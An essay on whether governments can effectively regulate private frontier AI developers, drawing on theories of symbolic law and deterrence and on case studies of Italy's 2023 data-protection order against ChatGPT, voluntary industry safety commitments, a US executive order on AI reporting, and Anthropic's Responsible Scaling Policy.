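# Can Public Regulation Control Privately Owned Frontier AI?

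## What makes a rule on AI developers effective or symbolic

Frontier AI regulation is governments' effort to control how companies build, use and release frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Some laws define these models by the amount of computation used to train them. Only a few companies can afford to train one, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI in the United States and DeepSeek and Alibaba in China. The company that trains a model and controls its release is called the developer, or the "provider" in European Union law.

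Governments began regulating AI in earnest after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Since then they have tried privacy orders, voluntary agreements, statutes, export controls and lawsuits. It is hard to establish whether any of these changes what a developer trains, tests and sells. Political scientists, sociologists and economists had studied similar questions for decades before ChatGPT.

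Part of the difficulty is peculiar to AI. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark, who works at Anthropic, trace it to how AI models are made. Programmers of ordinary software write the rules that turn inputs into outputs, but in machine learning they write a training procedure that produces the rules from data. Nobody can foresee everything the resulting model will do, and customers put a general model to uses that its developer never tried. A regulator who examines the designer's intentions therefore learns rather little about the product.

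### Who decides, and where the state can step in

A developer controls a model from the start of training, when the company chooses the data, the amount of computation and the behaviour to reward. It can keep the model's existence secret for months. Its staff then usually use the model for programming and research before any customer has access. Much can go wrong during this internal use, when the model can already do a lot of work.

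Testing overlaps with internal use. Developers look for dangerous capabilities and attack their own models to find weaknesses, a practice called red teaming. Hadfield and Clark describe a shift from internal teams towards outside testers such as the nonprofits METR and Apollo Research. But without a legal duty, the developer chooses the tester, sets the terms of access and decides what to do about the results.

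How a company releases a model matters a good deal for public control. It can run the model on its own servers and sell access, or it can publish the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, for anyone to download. Nobody can recall published weights. A developer that runs its own model can withdraw it, but can also keep changing it with new tools, new safeguards or further training, so the model people are using may differ from the one officials examined months earlier.

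An authority has five main ways into this sequence.

| Point of intervention | What an authority can do | Stage it affects most | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing hardware | Block or license sales of advanced chips; make data centres report large training runs | Training | Chips already sold stay in use, and better methods need fewer of them |
| Market access | Set conditions for offering a model in a territory; order its suspension or withdrawal | Release, later changes | The developer can stay out of the territory |
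| Disclosure | Demand safety policies, test results, incident reports or internal documents | All stages | The company words its own account unless officials can check it |
| Liability | Let injured people or public prosecutors sue over harm | Release, and testing indirectly | Courts usually act after the harm and must trace its cause |
| Public purchasing | Buy only from developers that accept conditions | Release, later changes | Only companies that want the contracts need care |

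Market access rules, liability and government purchasing work mainly once a model affects people outside the company that built it. Public authority is therefore weakest over a developer's internal use of its models, and disclosure is the most likely way to extend oversight to that use.

### Four tests

An effective rule makes a developer act differently from how it would have acted without the rule. A symbolic rule states a public value but leaves the conduct it addresses largely unchanged. Comparing a developer's conduct before and after a rule isn't enough to show that the rule was effective, because the developer might have changed anyway.

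Suppose a law requires developers to publish a safety policy, and all of them already do. They all comply immediately, but the law has changed nothing. If one of them wants to drop its policy two years later but keeps it because of the law, the rule becomes effective, even though its text is the same. So "symbolic" best describes a rule's effect on a particular developer during a particular period, rather than the statute itself.

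Four questions help to sort the cases:

1. Reach: does the rule cover the conduct that worries people, at the stage where it happens?
2. Information: can officials learn the facts without having to take the developer's word for them?
3. Leverage: can officials withhold, order or impose something that the developer cannot cheaply avoid?
4. Change: did the developer act differently because of the rule?

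Reach, information and leverage make change likely but don't guarantee it. Change sometimes comes without them, since some firms obey a law simply because it is the law. Of the four, change is the hardest to show. The best evidence is a difference that only the rule explains, such as a company delaying a product in one territory while selling it in another, or taking a costly step when a duty begins and dropping it when the duty lapses. A company's own explanation is weaker evidence, because the company may credit a law to look obedient or blame one to get it repealed.

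### Reassurance and paper compliance

The classic account of symbolic law comes from the American political scientist Murray Edelman. The economics site Econlib, in *a must read* (2010), quotes a passage from his book *The Symbolic Uses of Politics* on antitrust policy, utility regulation and banking controls. Edelman wrote that, to most voters, such statutes are useful largely as symbols, which reassure them that somebody has the threat under control. The public is large and poorly organised, so this reassurance quiets it, while small, organised groups pursue the tangible benefits. Econlib interprets the passage more harshly, saying that insiders stage political dramas to placate everyone else while they enrich themselves, which economists call rent-seeking.

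The milder version of the theory is more useful for AI. Edelman (1973), in *The State as a Provider of Symbolic Outputs*, studied the social and psychological processes by which government action shapes what people believe. These processes can occur without anyone intending to deceive. Legislators can sincerely vote for an AI safety law, and voters can feel reassured by it, even if the agency ends up with six staff and no power to see documents. But the theory can explain too much. The public may calm down after a law passes because the law soothed people or because it worked, so we need the tests of information and leverage to tell which.

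Lauren Edelman, a sociologist of law, examined how employers responded to American civil rights law in a 1992 article, which the podcast Talking About Organizations summarises in *Organizations and Law*. The Civil Rights Act forbade discrimination by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin but did not clearly define discrimination, so employers had to work out what it meant and how to measure their own compliance. They wrote policies, appointed officers and set up grievance procedures. Judges repeatedly saw these procedures in court cases and gradually came to treat them as signs that an employer had obeyed the law. Scholars call this legal endogeneity, meaning that the regulated party helps to produce the standard by which others judge it.

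Frontier AI seems prone to the same process. There is no settled measure of whether a model is safe enough, so a legislature may ask for a "reasonable" assessment or a safety framework, meaning the developer's published policy on severe risks, and leave developers to decide what it contains. Officials without a standard of their own will be tempted to compare companies' documents with one another and approve whatever looks normal. The documents may still have some value, and a safety team that exists for legal reasons may still find a real fault. But the team's existence proves little, so it matters more whether the team has ever stopped or delayed anything.

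Hadfield and Clark make a related complaint about technical standards. In 1836 the Franklin Institute, a private body, worked out safety standards for steamboat boilers, and the goal of preventing explosions didn't need a public vote. By contrast, a 2021 international standard on AI bias offers statistical measures for a wrong that courts elsewhere judge through concepts such as disparate impact and intent, under public institutions that answer to citizens. Some frontier risks resemble boiler explosions, since hardly anyone wants a model to help with a biological weapon. But it is still a political choice how much of that risk to accept in return for a useful product.

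### When a penalty deters

Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, treated obedience to law as an economic choice. Gary Becker, an economist at the University of Chicago, assumed that people break a rule when they expect more from the breach than from the best use of their time and resources elsewhere. He wrote the expected value of an offence as

EU = p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

Here EU is expected utility, the average worth of the gamble to the offender. Y is the income from the offence, including non-monetary benefits, f is the punishment converted into money, and p is the probability of conviction. U converts an amount of money into its worth to this particular offender. The offender keeps Y − f with probability p and all of Y with probability 1 − p.

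If the offender is risk-neutral, so that a sure million and a one-in-two chance of two million are worth the same, U drops out and EU is simply Y − p × f. Call the income from obeying L. Breaking the rule fails to pay when Y − p × f is less than L, which rearranges to

p × f > g

where g = Y − L is the gain from breaking the rule rather than keeping it. This is the deterrence condition: the probability of the penalty times its size must exceed the gain.

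Suppose a developer can earn an extra $50 million by skipping a required test and releasing early. If the chance of being penalized is one in ten, the penalty must exceed $500 million to deter the developer. If the chance is one in two, a penalty over $100 million is enough.

A reference text published by FindLaw uses a variant of the model in which a convicted offender also loses the gain. The penalty then deters a risk-neutral offender only if p × f > (1 − p) × g, so the one-in-ten case needs a penalty above $450 million. Becker's version probably suits AI better, because a company that reached the market first keeps the customers and the experience after paying the fine.

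Becker showed that the relative deterrent effects of conviction and punishment depend on people's attitude to risk. For people who enjoy risk, raising the chance of conviction deters more than raising the punishment by the same percentage, and the reverse holds for people who dislike risk. He cited studies of seven felonies across American states in which the probability of conviction usually had the larger effect. Those felonies were offences such as burglary and robbery, and it would be rash to infer from them how a company's board would respond.

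Becker also concluded that if offenders are risk-neutral, the cheapest policy is to catch very few of them and fine those few enormous sums, because catching people costs money and raising a fine costs almost nothing. Applied to AI, this would mean a tiny office with the power to levy huge fines.

Ayres and Braithwaite argue in *Responsive Regulation* (1992) that an agency whose only sanction is drastic, such as taking a television station off the air, will find it politically and morally impossible to use except in extraordinary cases. Firms know this, so p, the probability of punishment in Becker's model, has to include the chance that officials will be willing to impose the penalty. If officials discover half of all breaches, can prove half of those, and are willing to penalise one in five of those they can prove, p is one in twenty, and the penalty must be more than twenty times the gain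 to deter a breach. Raising the penalty, f, may then lower p, because officials use a more severe sanction less often.

Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed an "enforcement pyramid". Most enforcement happens at the base, where inspectors try persuasion. If that fails, they send a warning letter, then seek a civil fine, then a criminal prosecution, then a temporary shutdown or suspension of the licence, and finally they revoke the licence for good. Each threat is believable because the next step is never drastically harsher than the last. Braithwaite's *Convergence in Models of Regulatory Strategy* calls an agency at the base of such a pyramid a "Benign Big Gun", which can rely on persuasion because it has severe penalties and a range of milder ones in reserve. The EU's AI Act gives its enforcers a broadly similar range of escalating measures.

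The pyramid is based partly on the game theory of "tit for tat", in which the regulator cooperates until the firm cheats, then punishes it, and forgives it once it complies again. It also draws on fieldwork, much of it Braithwaite's, in nursing homes, coal mines and drug companies. Executives who had lived through scandals cared deeply about their reputation, even though serious financial damage was not widespread. Some people inside regulated firms also wanted the inspector to win. Mine safety directors would take an inspector aside, explain that head office had refused to pay for a repair, and point to the files. They talked because the inspector was civil and had the power to punish. An AI regulator's worst problem is lack of information, so a safety researcher with the same grievance could be more useful to it than published reports.

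According to the book, persuasion fails with a profit-seeking firm that meets the regulator only once, and fines fail with an organisation that would rather close than obey. Frontier developers and their regulators will deal with one another for years, which favours tit for tat. But a company that believes a single release will decide who leads the industry may act as if it will meet the regulator only once, and cheat.

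### Large markets and hired regulators

A state can hardly punish a company that has nothing to lose within its borders. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, used the term "Brussels effect" to explain how the European Union still influences companies far outside its own borders. The EU has a large market of wealthy consumers, the institutions to write and enforce rules, and the will to make them strict. Consumers, unlike capital, cannot move to a laxer jurisdiction. If a company also finds it cheaper to make one product for the world than to make two, it follows the strict rule everywhere, even if other countries pass no such law.

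That last condition is the doubtful one for AI. A developer trains a model once, at great expense, so a rule about training data or testing before release tends to affect the model everywhere. But features added afterwards are easy to switch off country by country, and the company can launch late in Europe or not at all. Bradford's argument is therefore stronger for duties that apply before release. Even then, it holds only if the developer wants the European market more than it dislikes the duty.

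Hadfield and Clark argue that governments lack the technical knowledge to turn broad aims into tests for a changing technology (the "technical deficit"), while leaving the job to industry gives public choices to people nobody elected (the "democratic deficit"). They propose using independent private regulators. The government would set the outcome, license firms that can show they achieve it, and require each developer to hire one. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), an earlier version of the proposal, contains the essential safeguard: private regulators may compete for clients by being cheaper or less burdensome, but they lose their licence if they compete by being laxer about the public goal.

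In their worked example on biological weapons, a government would require every frontier developer, from a set date, to have a paid contract with a licensed red-teaming company. An expert panel would license companies whose testing warrants "high confidence" that a model does not increase non-state groups' ability to make listed toxins. The panel would begin with judgement and add numerical measures as it learned more.

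Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that a regulator that sells its services to the firms it supervises has a reason to please them. Credit-rating agencies did badly in the 2008 financial crisis with no formal government oversight, and American aviation officials oversaw Boeing too weakly before the 737 MAX crashes. Hadfield and Clark also acknowledge that competition between regulators needs enough clients, and two or three developers will not sustain it. That seems to me the most serious objection for frontier models. Supervising ten private regulators instead of a thousand firms saves a government a great deal of work. With only half a dozen developers, it saves very little, and the government still needs experts good enough to catch a bad regulator.

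### The argument over whether states can govern these firms

The pessimistic case has four parts. Legislatures move more slowly than the technology, which writers on technology law call the "pacing problem". Hadfield and Clark's proposal for regulatory markets, for example, came out as a preprint in December 2019, a few months after OpenAI released GPT-2, and reached its journal version in 2026, several generations of models later. Companies can also outbid governments for engineers. Their services cross borders easily, while states are slow to agree on common rules. An effort that began in 1992 to harmonise the rules for medical devices had failed after twenty years. Most importantly, a government that fears losing a race with China may not want to enforce its own law. Hadfield and Clark concede that their model cannot create political will, and no other design can either.

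Speed is a strong objection to a statute that fixes technical details, but a weak one to a statute that lets an agency demand documents or stop a release. Rivalry is the strongest objection because it undermines a regulator's leverage even where its legal power is complete.

The optimistic case begins with how conspicuous frontier developers are. They need scarce chips, enormous data centres, investors and paying customers, and cannot easily hide or relocate all of these. There are few such companies, so officials can get to know each one. Governments can also write technical rules in time. China's measures on generative AI took effect in August 2023, and a Chinese standards body soon translated them into numerical thresholds. A model must refuse at least 95 percent of the test questions it should refuse, and no more than 5 percent of those it should answer.

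China's example also weakens the claim that rivals never regulate, though it applies poorly to democracies. Chinese law requires private companies to maintain a Communist Party organisation, which lets the state see what happens inside them. Hadfield and Clark report that some observers think China's AI rules mostly appease industry. The effect of the numerical standards on the quality and cost of the models is unknown.

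Strict rules may help the firms that must follow them. *Responsive Regulation* cites the business scholar Michael Porter, who argued that tough product standards push companies to improve and prepare them for demanding buyers abroad. This is plausible where customers can recognise a safer product, but less so where the danger is to people other than the customer, as with a model that helps someone attack a hospital's computers.

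Some critics accept that binding rules can work but worry that they will favour the largest companies. Much of the cost of compliance is fixed. A company needs lawyers, evaluators and paperwork whether it has a million customers or a hundred million, so the burden is proportionally lightest on the largest firm. An incumbent might therefore welcome a licence requirement that keeps challengers out, and the public would mistake a rule that partly protects the incumbent for one that only restrains it. Legislators can exempt small companies by setting a threshold of revenue or computation, but a challenger then crosses it at about the time it becomes a serious rival. However, training a frontier model already costs so much that compliance may add little to the barrier to entry.

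The four tests do not detect this problem, because a rule can change conduct and also entrench incumbents. The design of the duty matters as much as its cost. A company that runs its model on its own servers can monitor or withdraw it when ordered to, but one that has published the weights can do neither. A law that requires both would therefore, in practice, forbid publishing the weights.

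## From 2023: data-protection orders against ChatGPT

In March 2023 Italy became the first Western country to act against ChatGPT, according to AFP's *Italy fines OpenAI 15 million euros after ChatGPT probe* (2024). Italy had no statute on AI and acted through its data-protection authority, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali (the Garante), which enforces the European Union's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR).

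The GDPR governs what organisations do with information about identifiable people, whatever technology they use. It covered ChatGPT because OpenAI had trained its models on text from the web, which is full of such information. It also covers companies with no office in the EU if they offer a service to people there. The Garante could already demand documents, order a company to stop using data, and impose fines of up to €20 million or 4 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever was higher. Il Foglio (2023) commented that the Garante had reminded the public that Europe already regulated AI through data protection.

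Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), the decision that fined OpenAI, records that the company later disputed part of this. OpenAI argued that it had released ChatGPT in November 2022 as a free research preview, and that the GDPR began to apply only when Europeans discovered ChatGPT and used it as a service. The Garante answered that offering a service depends on what the company does, and that OpenAI had offered one by putting a free, easy tool online for the whole world. Besides, OpenAI's lawyers had started on the GDPR paperwork within six weeks of the launch.

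### Four weeks offline

On 20 March 2023 a bug let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations. OpenAI said the bug might also have exposed the names, email addresses and last four card digits of some subscribers, 440 of them in Italy. Ten days later the Garante's president, acting alone, signed an urgent order that temporarily barred OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy. The four-member board had a month to confirm the order or let it lapse.

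The Garante gave four grounds: OpenAI had not told people it was collecting their data, it had no legal basis for training on that data, ChatGPT sometimes produced false statements about real people, and nothing stopped children under 13 from signing up, although OpenAI's terms excluded them. OpenAI could hardly run the service in Italy without processing Italians' data, so it blocked users there and offered to cooperate, as the European Audiovisual Observatory reported.

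On 11 April the Garante agreed to suspend the order if OpenAI met nine conditions, most of them by 30 April. The table lists the main ones.

| What the Garante required | Before the order, by the Garante's account | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| A notice telling users and non-users how OpenAI trains on their data | A privacy policy in English only, silent on training | Published a notice and linked it from the login and registration pages |
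| A way for non-users to object to training | None | Put up an online form for people across Europe |
| A way for users to keep their chats out of training | A request to customer support, then an online form from February 2023 | Made the form easier to find |
| A legal basis for training other than the contract with the user | None documented before launch | Named "legitimate interest" |
| An age gate, then a plan for verifying age | No check | Asked for a date of birth; later hired a contractor to check ages in Italy |

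Under the GDPR, a "legitimate interest" is a purpose that lets a company use data without consent, unless the rights of the people concerned outweigh it.

ChatGPT became available again in Italy on 28 April, two days before the deadline, as Blitz Quotidiano's *ChatGpt è tornata di nuovo disponibile in Italia* reported. That was four weeks after the order and seventeen days after the regulator set its conditions.

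### What the block changed

The age checks are the best evidence that the order changed OpenAI's conduct, because the company had none before. In September 2023 it told the Garante that it had hired Yoti, an online age-verification company, and by November users could prove their age with a selfie, an identity document or a credit card. OpenAI adopted this system only in Italy, while maintaining that neither Italian law nor the GDPR required it, so it most likely did so because the Garante demanded it.

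OpenAI told the Garante at a hearing in April 2024 that it had introduced the opt-out form for non-users only after the Garante stepped in. OpenAI opened the form to people across the EU, as IAPP's *Garante permits reactivation of ChatGPT in Italy* noted, so other Europeans benefited from an order that their own authorities had not made.

Much of the rest took little effort or was already under way. Users could already keep their chats out of training before the Garante intervened. OpenAI had updated its privacy policy on 14 March 2023, before the leak, and said it had always relied on legitimate interest for training, so naming that basis clearly may have changed only a document. The first age gate relied on users to enter their true date of birth. The Garante had asked for a gate that excluded all minors, but OpenAI turned away only under-13s and admitted older teenagers who confirmed that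 a parent had agreed.

OpenAI changed little about how ChatGPT handled false statements about people in the spring of 2023. It told the Garante that it was still researching how to correct them. It later explained that when it could not fix an error by further training, it stopped the model from mentioning the person's information at all. When the service resumed, it still used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The Garante had not asked OpenAI to retrain these models or delete their training data.

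The threat to market access led OpenAI to change the notices, forms and sign-up process around the model within weeks, though not the model itself. This was still a reasonable result for a privacy order, since most of the Garante's demands concerned people's ability to find out how their data was used and to object.

OpenAI's reason for giving way is less obvious. Dataconomy's *Italy slaps OpenAI with a €15M fine over GDPR breach in ChatGPT* (2024) reports the company's claim that the eventual €15 million fine was nearly 20 times its Italian revenue in the period, which would put that revenue below €1 million. ChatGPT had 1.8 million monthly users in Italy, but few can have been paying. OpenAI probably had more to fear from other regulators following Italy's example. It had no establishment in the EU at the time, so every national authority could act against it separately, and it told the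 Garante that its staff of fewer than 400 had to answer requests from many of these authorities. If that was the reason, the Garante's leverage came largely from the possibility that France, Germany and Spain would do the same.

### What the Garante could find out, and what lay outside its law

After the emergency order, the Garante sent OpenAI two formal requests for information. OpenAI disclosed that more than 99 percent of the data for the first stage of training came from public sources such as Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, and that it could not exclude personal information in advance. It also handed over its internal assessments. The first draft of its data-protection assessment was dated 24 February 2023, almost three months after ChatGPT's launch, and the paper justifying legitimate interest had no date. The Garante therefore concluded that OpenAI could not prove it had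 chosen a legal basis before it began processing personal data.

Officials could therefore find the company's faults in its own files, but on technical matters they relied much more on what it told them. OpenAI described its filters for personal data and cited a study that found its models invented facts less often than competitors' models. The Garante noted these statements but referred the question of accuracy to its Irish counterpart without deciding it.

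OpenAI also told the Garante that, before releasing GPT-4, it had brought in outside experts to look for harmful answers. None of the violations the Garante found concerned this safety testing, and it is difficult to see how one could have, because the GDPR protects people whose data a company uses. A model does not fall under the GDPR merely because it could help someone attack a power grid or make a toxin, and a developer would not have broken the GDPR by skipping tests for such abilities. The Garante could ask on what legal basis OpenAI had trained GPT-4, but not whether the model was safe to release. The EU gave itself powers over the models only later, in the AI Act.

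### The fine

The Garante opened penalty proceedings in January 2024 and reached its decision on 2 November. On 20 December it announced a fine of €15 million, which it had divided into three parts.

- €9 million for the missing legal basis, the poor privacy policy and the lack of age checks, which it treated as one connected course of conduct.
- €320,000 for failing to report the March 2023 leak to the Garante. OpenAI had reported it within the 72 hours that the GDPR allows, but to the Irish authority, one day before it set up its Irish subsidiary.
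- €5.68 million for disobeying the ninth condition of April 2023, a publicity campaign on Italian radio, television, newspapers and the internet, with content agreed in advance.

More than a third of the fine was thus for a mishandled publicity campaign. OpenAI had taken out advertisements in two newspapers, arranged an interview with its chief technology officer, and prepared a web page and a video without first clearing the content with the Garante. The Garante objected strongly, and it now ordered a second campaign lasting six months.

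The total was about 1.58 percent of OpenAI's 2023 turnover of roughly €948 million, which put the legal maximum at about €38 million. The Garante counted OpenAI's later improvements in its favour. OpenAI could have settled by paying half within 60 days, but it appealed. It called the fine "disproportionate", according to ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations*.

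Becker's deterrence condition compares the penalty with what OpenAI gained by launching without the paperwork, which was an early start with a product used all over the world. The €15 million fine was huge relative to revenue from Italian subscriptions, but a developer in the same position would probably launch again and treat the fine as a cost of doing so.

### The annulment

OpenAI never had to test that calculation, because on 18 March 2026 a judge of the Tribunale di Roma (2026), Rome's court of first instance, ruled that the wrong country's authority had made the decision and annulled all of it.

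Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", a company established in the EU deals mainly with the data-protection authority of the country where it has its main or only establishment. That authority leads cross-border cases and coordinates with the others. A company with no establishment in the EU does not have this protection, and OpenAI had none when the Garante intervened. The Irish authority formally recognised OpenAI's Dublin subsidiary on 15 February 2024, less than three weeks after the Garante opened the penalty proceedings.

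The Garante saw the difficulty and tried to divide the case. It referred the continuing violations to Ireland, including the questions of accuracy and whether legitimate interest could justify the training. It kept those it considered complete before February 2024, such as the failure to report the leak. The court found no legal basis for that division. It relied on a 2019 opinion of the European Data Protection Board, which brings the national authorities together. Under that opinion, any pending case moves to the lead authority if the company sets up in the EU before a final decision. The board wrote that the problem arose "mainly" with continuing violations, and the judge read "mainly" to mean that it could also arise with completed ones. She added that the Garante's approach was backwards, because an authority would have to examine the substance of a violation to learn whether it had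 the right to examine it.

ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* explains that the court decided only the first of OpenAI's ten grounds of appeal. The judgment therefore doesn't settle whether OpenAI committed the violations. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) called the findings against OpenAI difficult to contest on the merits, though its author had doubted the size of the fine, which was close to the €20 million imposed on Clearview AI, a company notorious for mass facial recognition.

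The court had suspended the fine in March 2025, on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee for the full amount. The annulment also ended the guarantee. Unless a higher court restores the decision, OpenAI owes nothing and does not have to run the second campaign.

### The GDPR's record on generative AI

In the three years between the emergency order and the judgment, ChatGPT went from a research preview to one of the most widely used products in the world. Italy was not unusually slow. Cross-Border Data Forum sums up European enforcement against generative AI as "A Lot of Noise, One Fine, Zero Survivors". According to the court, other national authorities had opened cases against OpenAI over the same conduct and then handed their files to Ireland. If there was only one fine, Ireland had still not fined OpenAI in those cases by March 2026, two years after taking them over.

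The GDPR can still be effective in other cases. The Irish authority fined Meta €1.2 billion in May 2023 for sending Europeans' data to the United States, but Meta had been running a mature business from Dublin for years. A company with a new product may change its structure, its terms and the product itself while officials are still collecting evidence, so the conduct in question may be over by the time they decide. Everything the Garante fined OpenAI for dated from the four months between the launch and the emergency order, except the publicity campaign, which was due in May 2023.

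PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026) draws a harsher lesson from the ruling, that companies can exploit the cross-border system. OpenAI's case is weak evidence of deliberate evasion. The company said it was already working on an Irish subsidiary before the leak, and it is ordinary for a growing American firm to want a single European base. But whatever the motive, setting up a base had the same effect. Any national authority could fine OpenAI before then, but afterwards the company could expect to deal with a single lead authority, even over its earlier conduct.

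The court left the emergency power in place. It annulled the fining decision but not the order of March 2023, and acknowledged that any national authority may still take provisional measures when people's rights need urgent protection. In early 2025, as Garante Privacy (2026) recounts, the Garante again restricted the processing of Italian users' data, this time by the two Chinese companies behind DeepSeek, a chatbot that had gained millions of downloads within days. An Italian official can still order a temporary halt against OpenAI in an emergency, but a lasting order or a fine would now normally have to come from Dublin.

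## 2023–2026: voluntary commitments and company safety policies

In 2023 neither the Garante nor anyone in the United States government had the power to ask whether GPT-4 was safe to release. President Biden's administration asked the companies for promises instead. In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI accepted eight commitments, as EPIC's *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023) reported. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024.

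The British and South Korean governments obtained a second set of promises at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists 16 signatories, including xAI, China's Zhipu.ai and two organisations from the United Arab Emirates.

| | White House, July 2023 | Seoul, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Who signed | Seven American companies, later 16 in all | 16 companies, later 20 |
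| Models covered | Mostly those more powerful than any already released | Those that match or exceed the most advanced |
| Main promises | Red-team new models; protect unreleased weights; report on capabilities and limits; mark AI-made images and sound | Publish a safety framework; set risk thresholds; stop if a model's risk stays above them |
| What outsiders could check | Whether reports, bug bounties and watermarks existed | Whether a framework existed, and what it contained |
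| Penalty for a breach | None | None |

Some of the White House commitments were easy to check, such as the promise to publish reports on major new models. But the companies also promised to prioritise research on societal risks and to help with problems such as cancer and climate change. These promises were almost impossible to break, because any large AI company could claim to be doing such work already. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) also limited the commitments about particular models to those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", so they did not require a developer slightly behind the leader to test a new model or report on it.

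The Seoul promises were more demanding. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to set thresholds at which a model's risk would be intolerable. If it could not bring the risk below those thresholds, it would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". But each company chose its own thresholds. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the text, which also allowed signatories to keep sensitive commercial information from the public. They could change their approach to any of the promises, including the promise not to develop or deploy, as long as they gave their reasons publicly.

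The deadline for publishing a framework did prompt some companies to act. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs in early February 2025, days before the Paris summit opened, and the timing is hard to explain otherwise. Others missed the deadline. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted 20 companies that had promised to publish a framework and 12 that had published one, so at least eight had not. The count was still 12 in March 2026, according to Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the Centre for the Governance of AI.

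According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, ministers at the Seoul summit aimed to develop proposals for shared risk thresholds in time for the Paris summit. The Paris summit ended without agreed thresholds, so companies continued to set their own.

American consumer-protection law offered one possible remedy for a broken promise. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can sue a company that deceives consumers, and a false public promise can count as deception. But the FTC would struggle to prove that a company had failed to "work toward" a goal.

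### Scoring the companies

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scores the 16 companies that signed the White House commitments on what they have publicly disclosed, using a rubric based on the eight commitments. OpenAI scored highest with 83 percent and Apple lowest with 13 percent, and the average was a little over half. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, for which 11 scored zero.

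A company that protected its weights well but disclosed nothing would score zero, the same as one that did nothing, and companies have good reason to keep security arrangements quiet. Scores can also be too high, since a company can earn marks by describing a test that no outsider has confirmed. Apple's score needs particular care because the company signed a year late and was not competing to build the most powerful general model, so parts of the commitments may hardly have applied to it.

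The researchers blamed the design of the commitments. The wording was often too vague to establish what a company had to do, and the White House had created no way to monitor the companies or inform the public. More than two years later, it was still highly uncertain from public information what the companies had done.

The scores also cannot show what the commitments changed, because a company may already have been doing what it promised. OpenAI, for instance, had outsiders test GPT-4 months before it promised the White House that it would red-team its models.

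### A reporting duty under one president

Biden made part of this compulsory on 30 October 2023 with Executive Order 14110. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from industry for national defence. Companies had to report to the Commerce Department if they trained, or planned to train, a model with more than 10^26 arithmetical operations, about five times the usual outside estimate for GPT-4. The threshold was 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters too.

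The order covered much of the same ground as the July commitments, but it required companies to tell officials about their training plans, their protection of the weights and the results of their red-teaming. This let officials learn about weight security, on which companies had disclosed least to the public, without the details reaching thieves. Companies also had to start reporting during training, well before any release.

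The reporting duty in President Biden's October 2023 executive order gave officials no power to stop a release, and they still depended on the companies' accounts. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a regulation that would have required quarterly reports, but never finalized it. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, so the duty lasted less than fifteen months. The department did not publish what it received, so outsiders cannot tell whether the duty changed what any company did.

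The order was binding, but Biden had issued it without a vote in Congress, so his successor could cancel it the same way. The companies had promised to keep their voluntary White House commitments until regulation on the same issues came into force, so those commitments formally remained in effect after the binding duty ended.

### How a safety framework works

With the federal duty gone, American developers' handling of severe risks depended largely on their own safety frameworks. Anthropic published the first of these, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It consisted of promises to have particular safeguards in place if a model could do a particular dangerous thing.

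To address the risk of biological weapons, a company first defines a capability threshold. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), one threshold is the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a chemical or biological weapon capable of catastrophic damage. The company then tests the model for that ability with questions, practical tasks or trials in which people attempt laboratory work with the model's help. Testers have to draw out the model's best performance, because a determined user may get more from it than a hurried test would show.

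If the company cannot show that the model is below the threshold, stronger safeguards apply. Anthropic calls this set ASL-3, for "AI Safety Level 3". It includes controls against theft of the model's weights, as well as classifiers, which are separate programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who oversees the policy, make the final decision on risk and release. They inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic. The board and the trust must approve the decision only if the company's case relies heavily on the argument that its model adds little to the risk that other developers already create.

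The testing is the weakest part. Anthropic (2026), explaining its latest rewrite of the policy, admitted that its models now pass most of the quick biological tests, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but those tests don't show that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to settle the matter, but the results were ambiguous. Such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. The company turned on the ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 as a precaution, without knowing whether a model had crossed the threshold.

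Anthropic also judges its own breaches of the policy. In October 2024 it listed four ways it had fallen short in the policy's first year. For example, it had finished one round of tests three days late and had left out some standard techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, an omission that can make a model look safer than it is. Anthropic concluded that these lapses had posed minimal danger. It then lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six and dropped a fixed safety margin that it had been unable to measure.

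In May 2025, the month it first applied ASL-3, Anthropic narrowed the security standard so that it no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders. It reasoned that the biological danger came mainly from large numbers of users getting past the safeguards rather than from a few employees stealing the weights. That may well be right, but an outside inspector would at least have made the company defend that reasoning before changing the standard.

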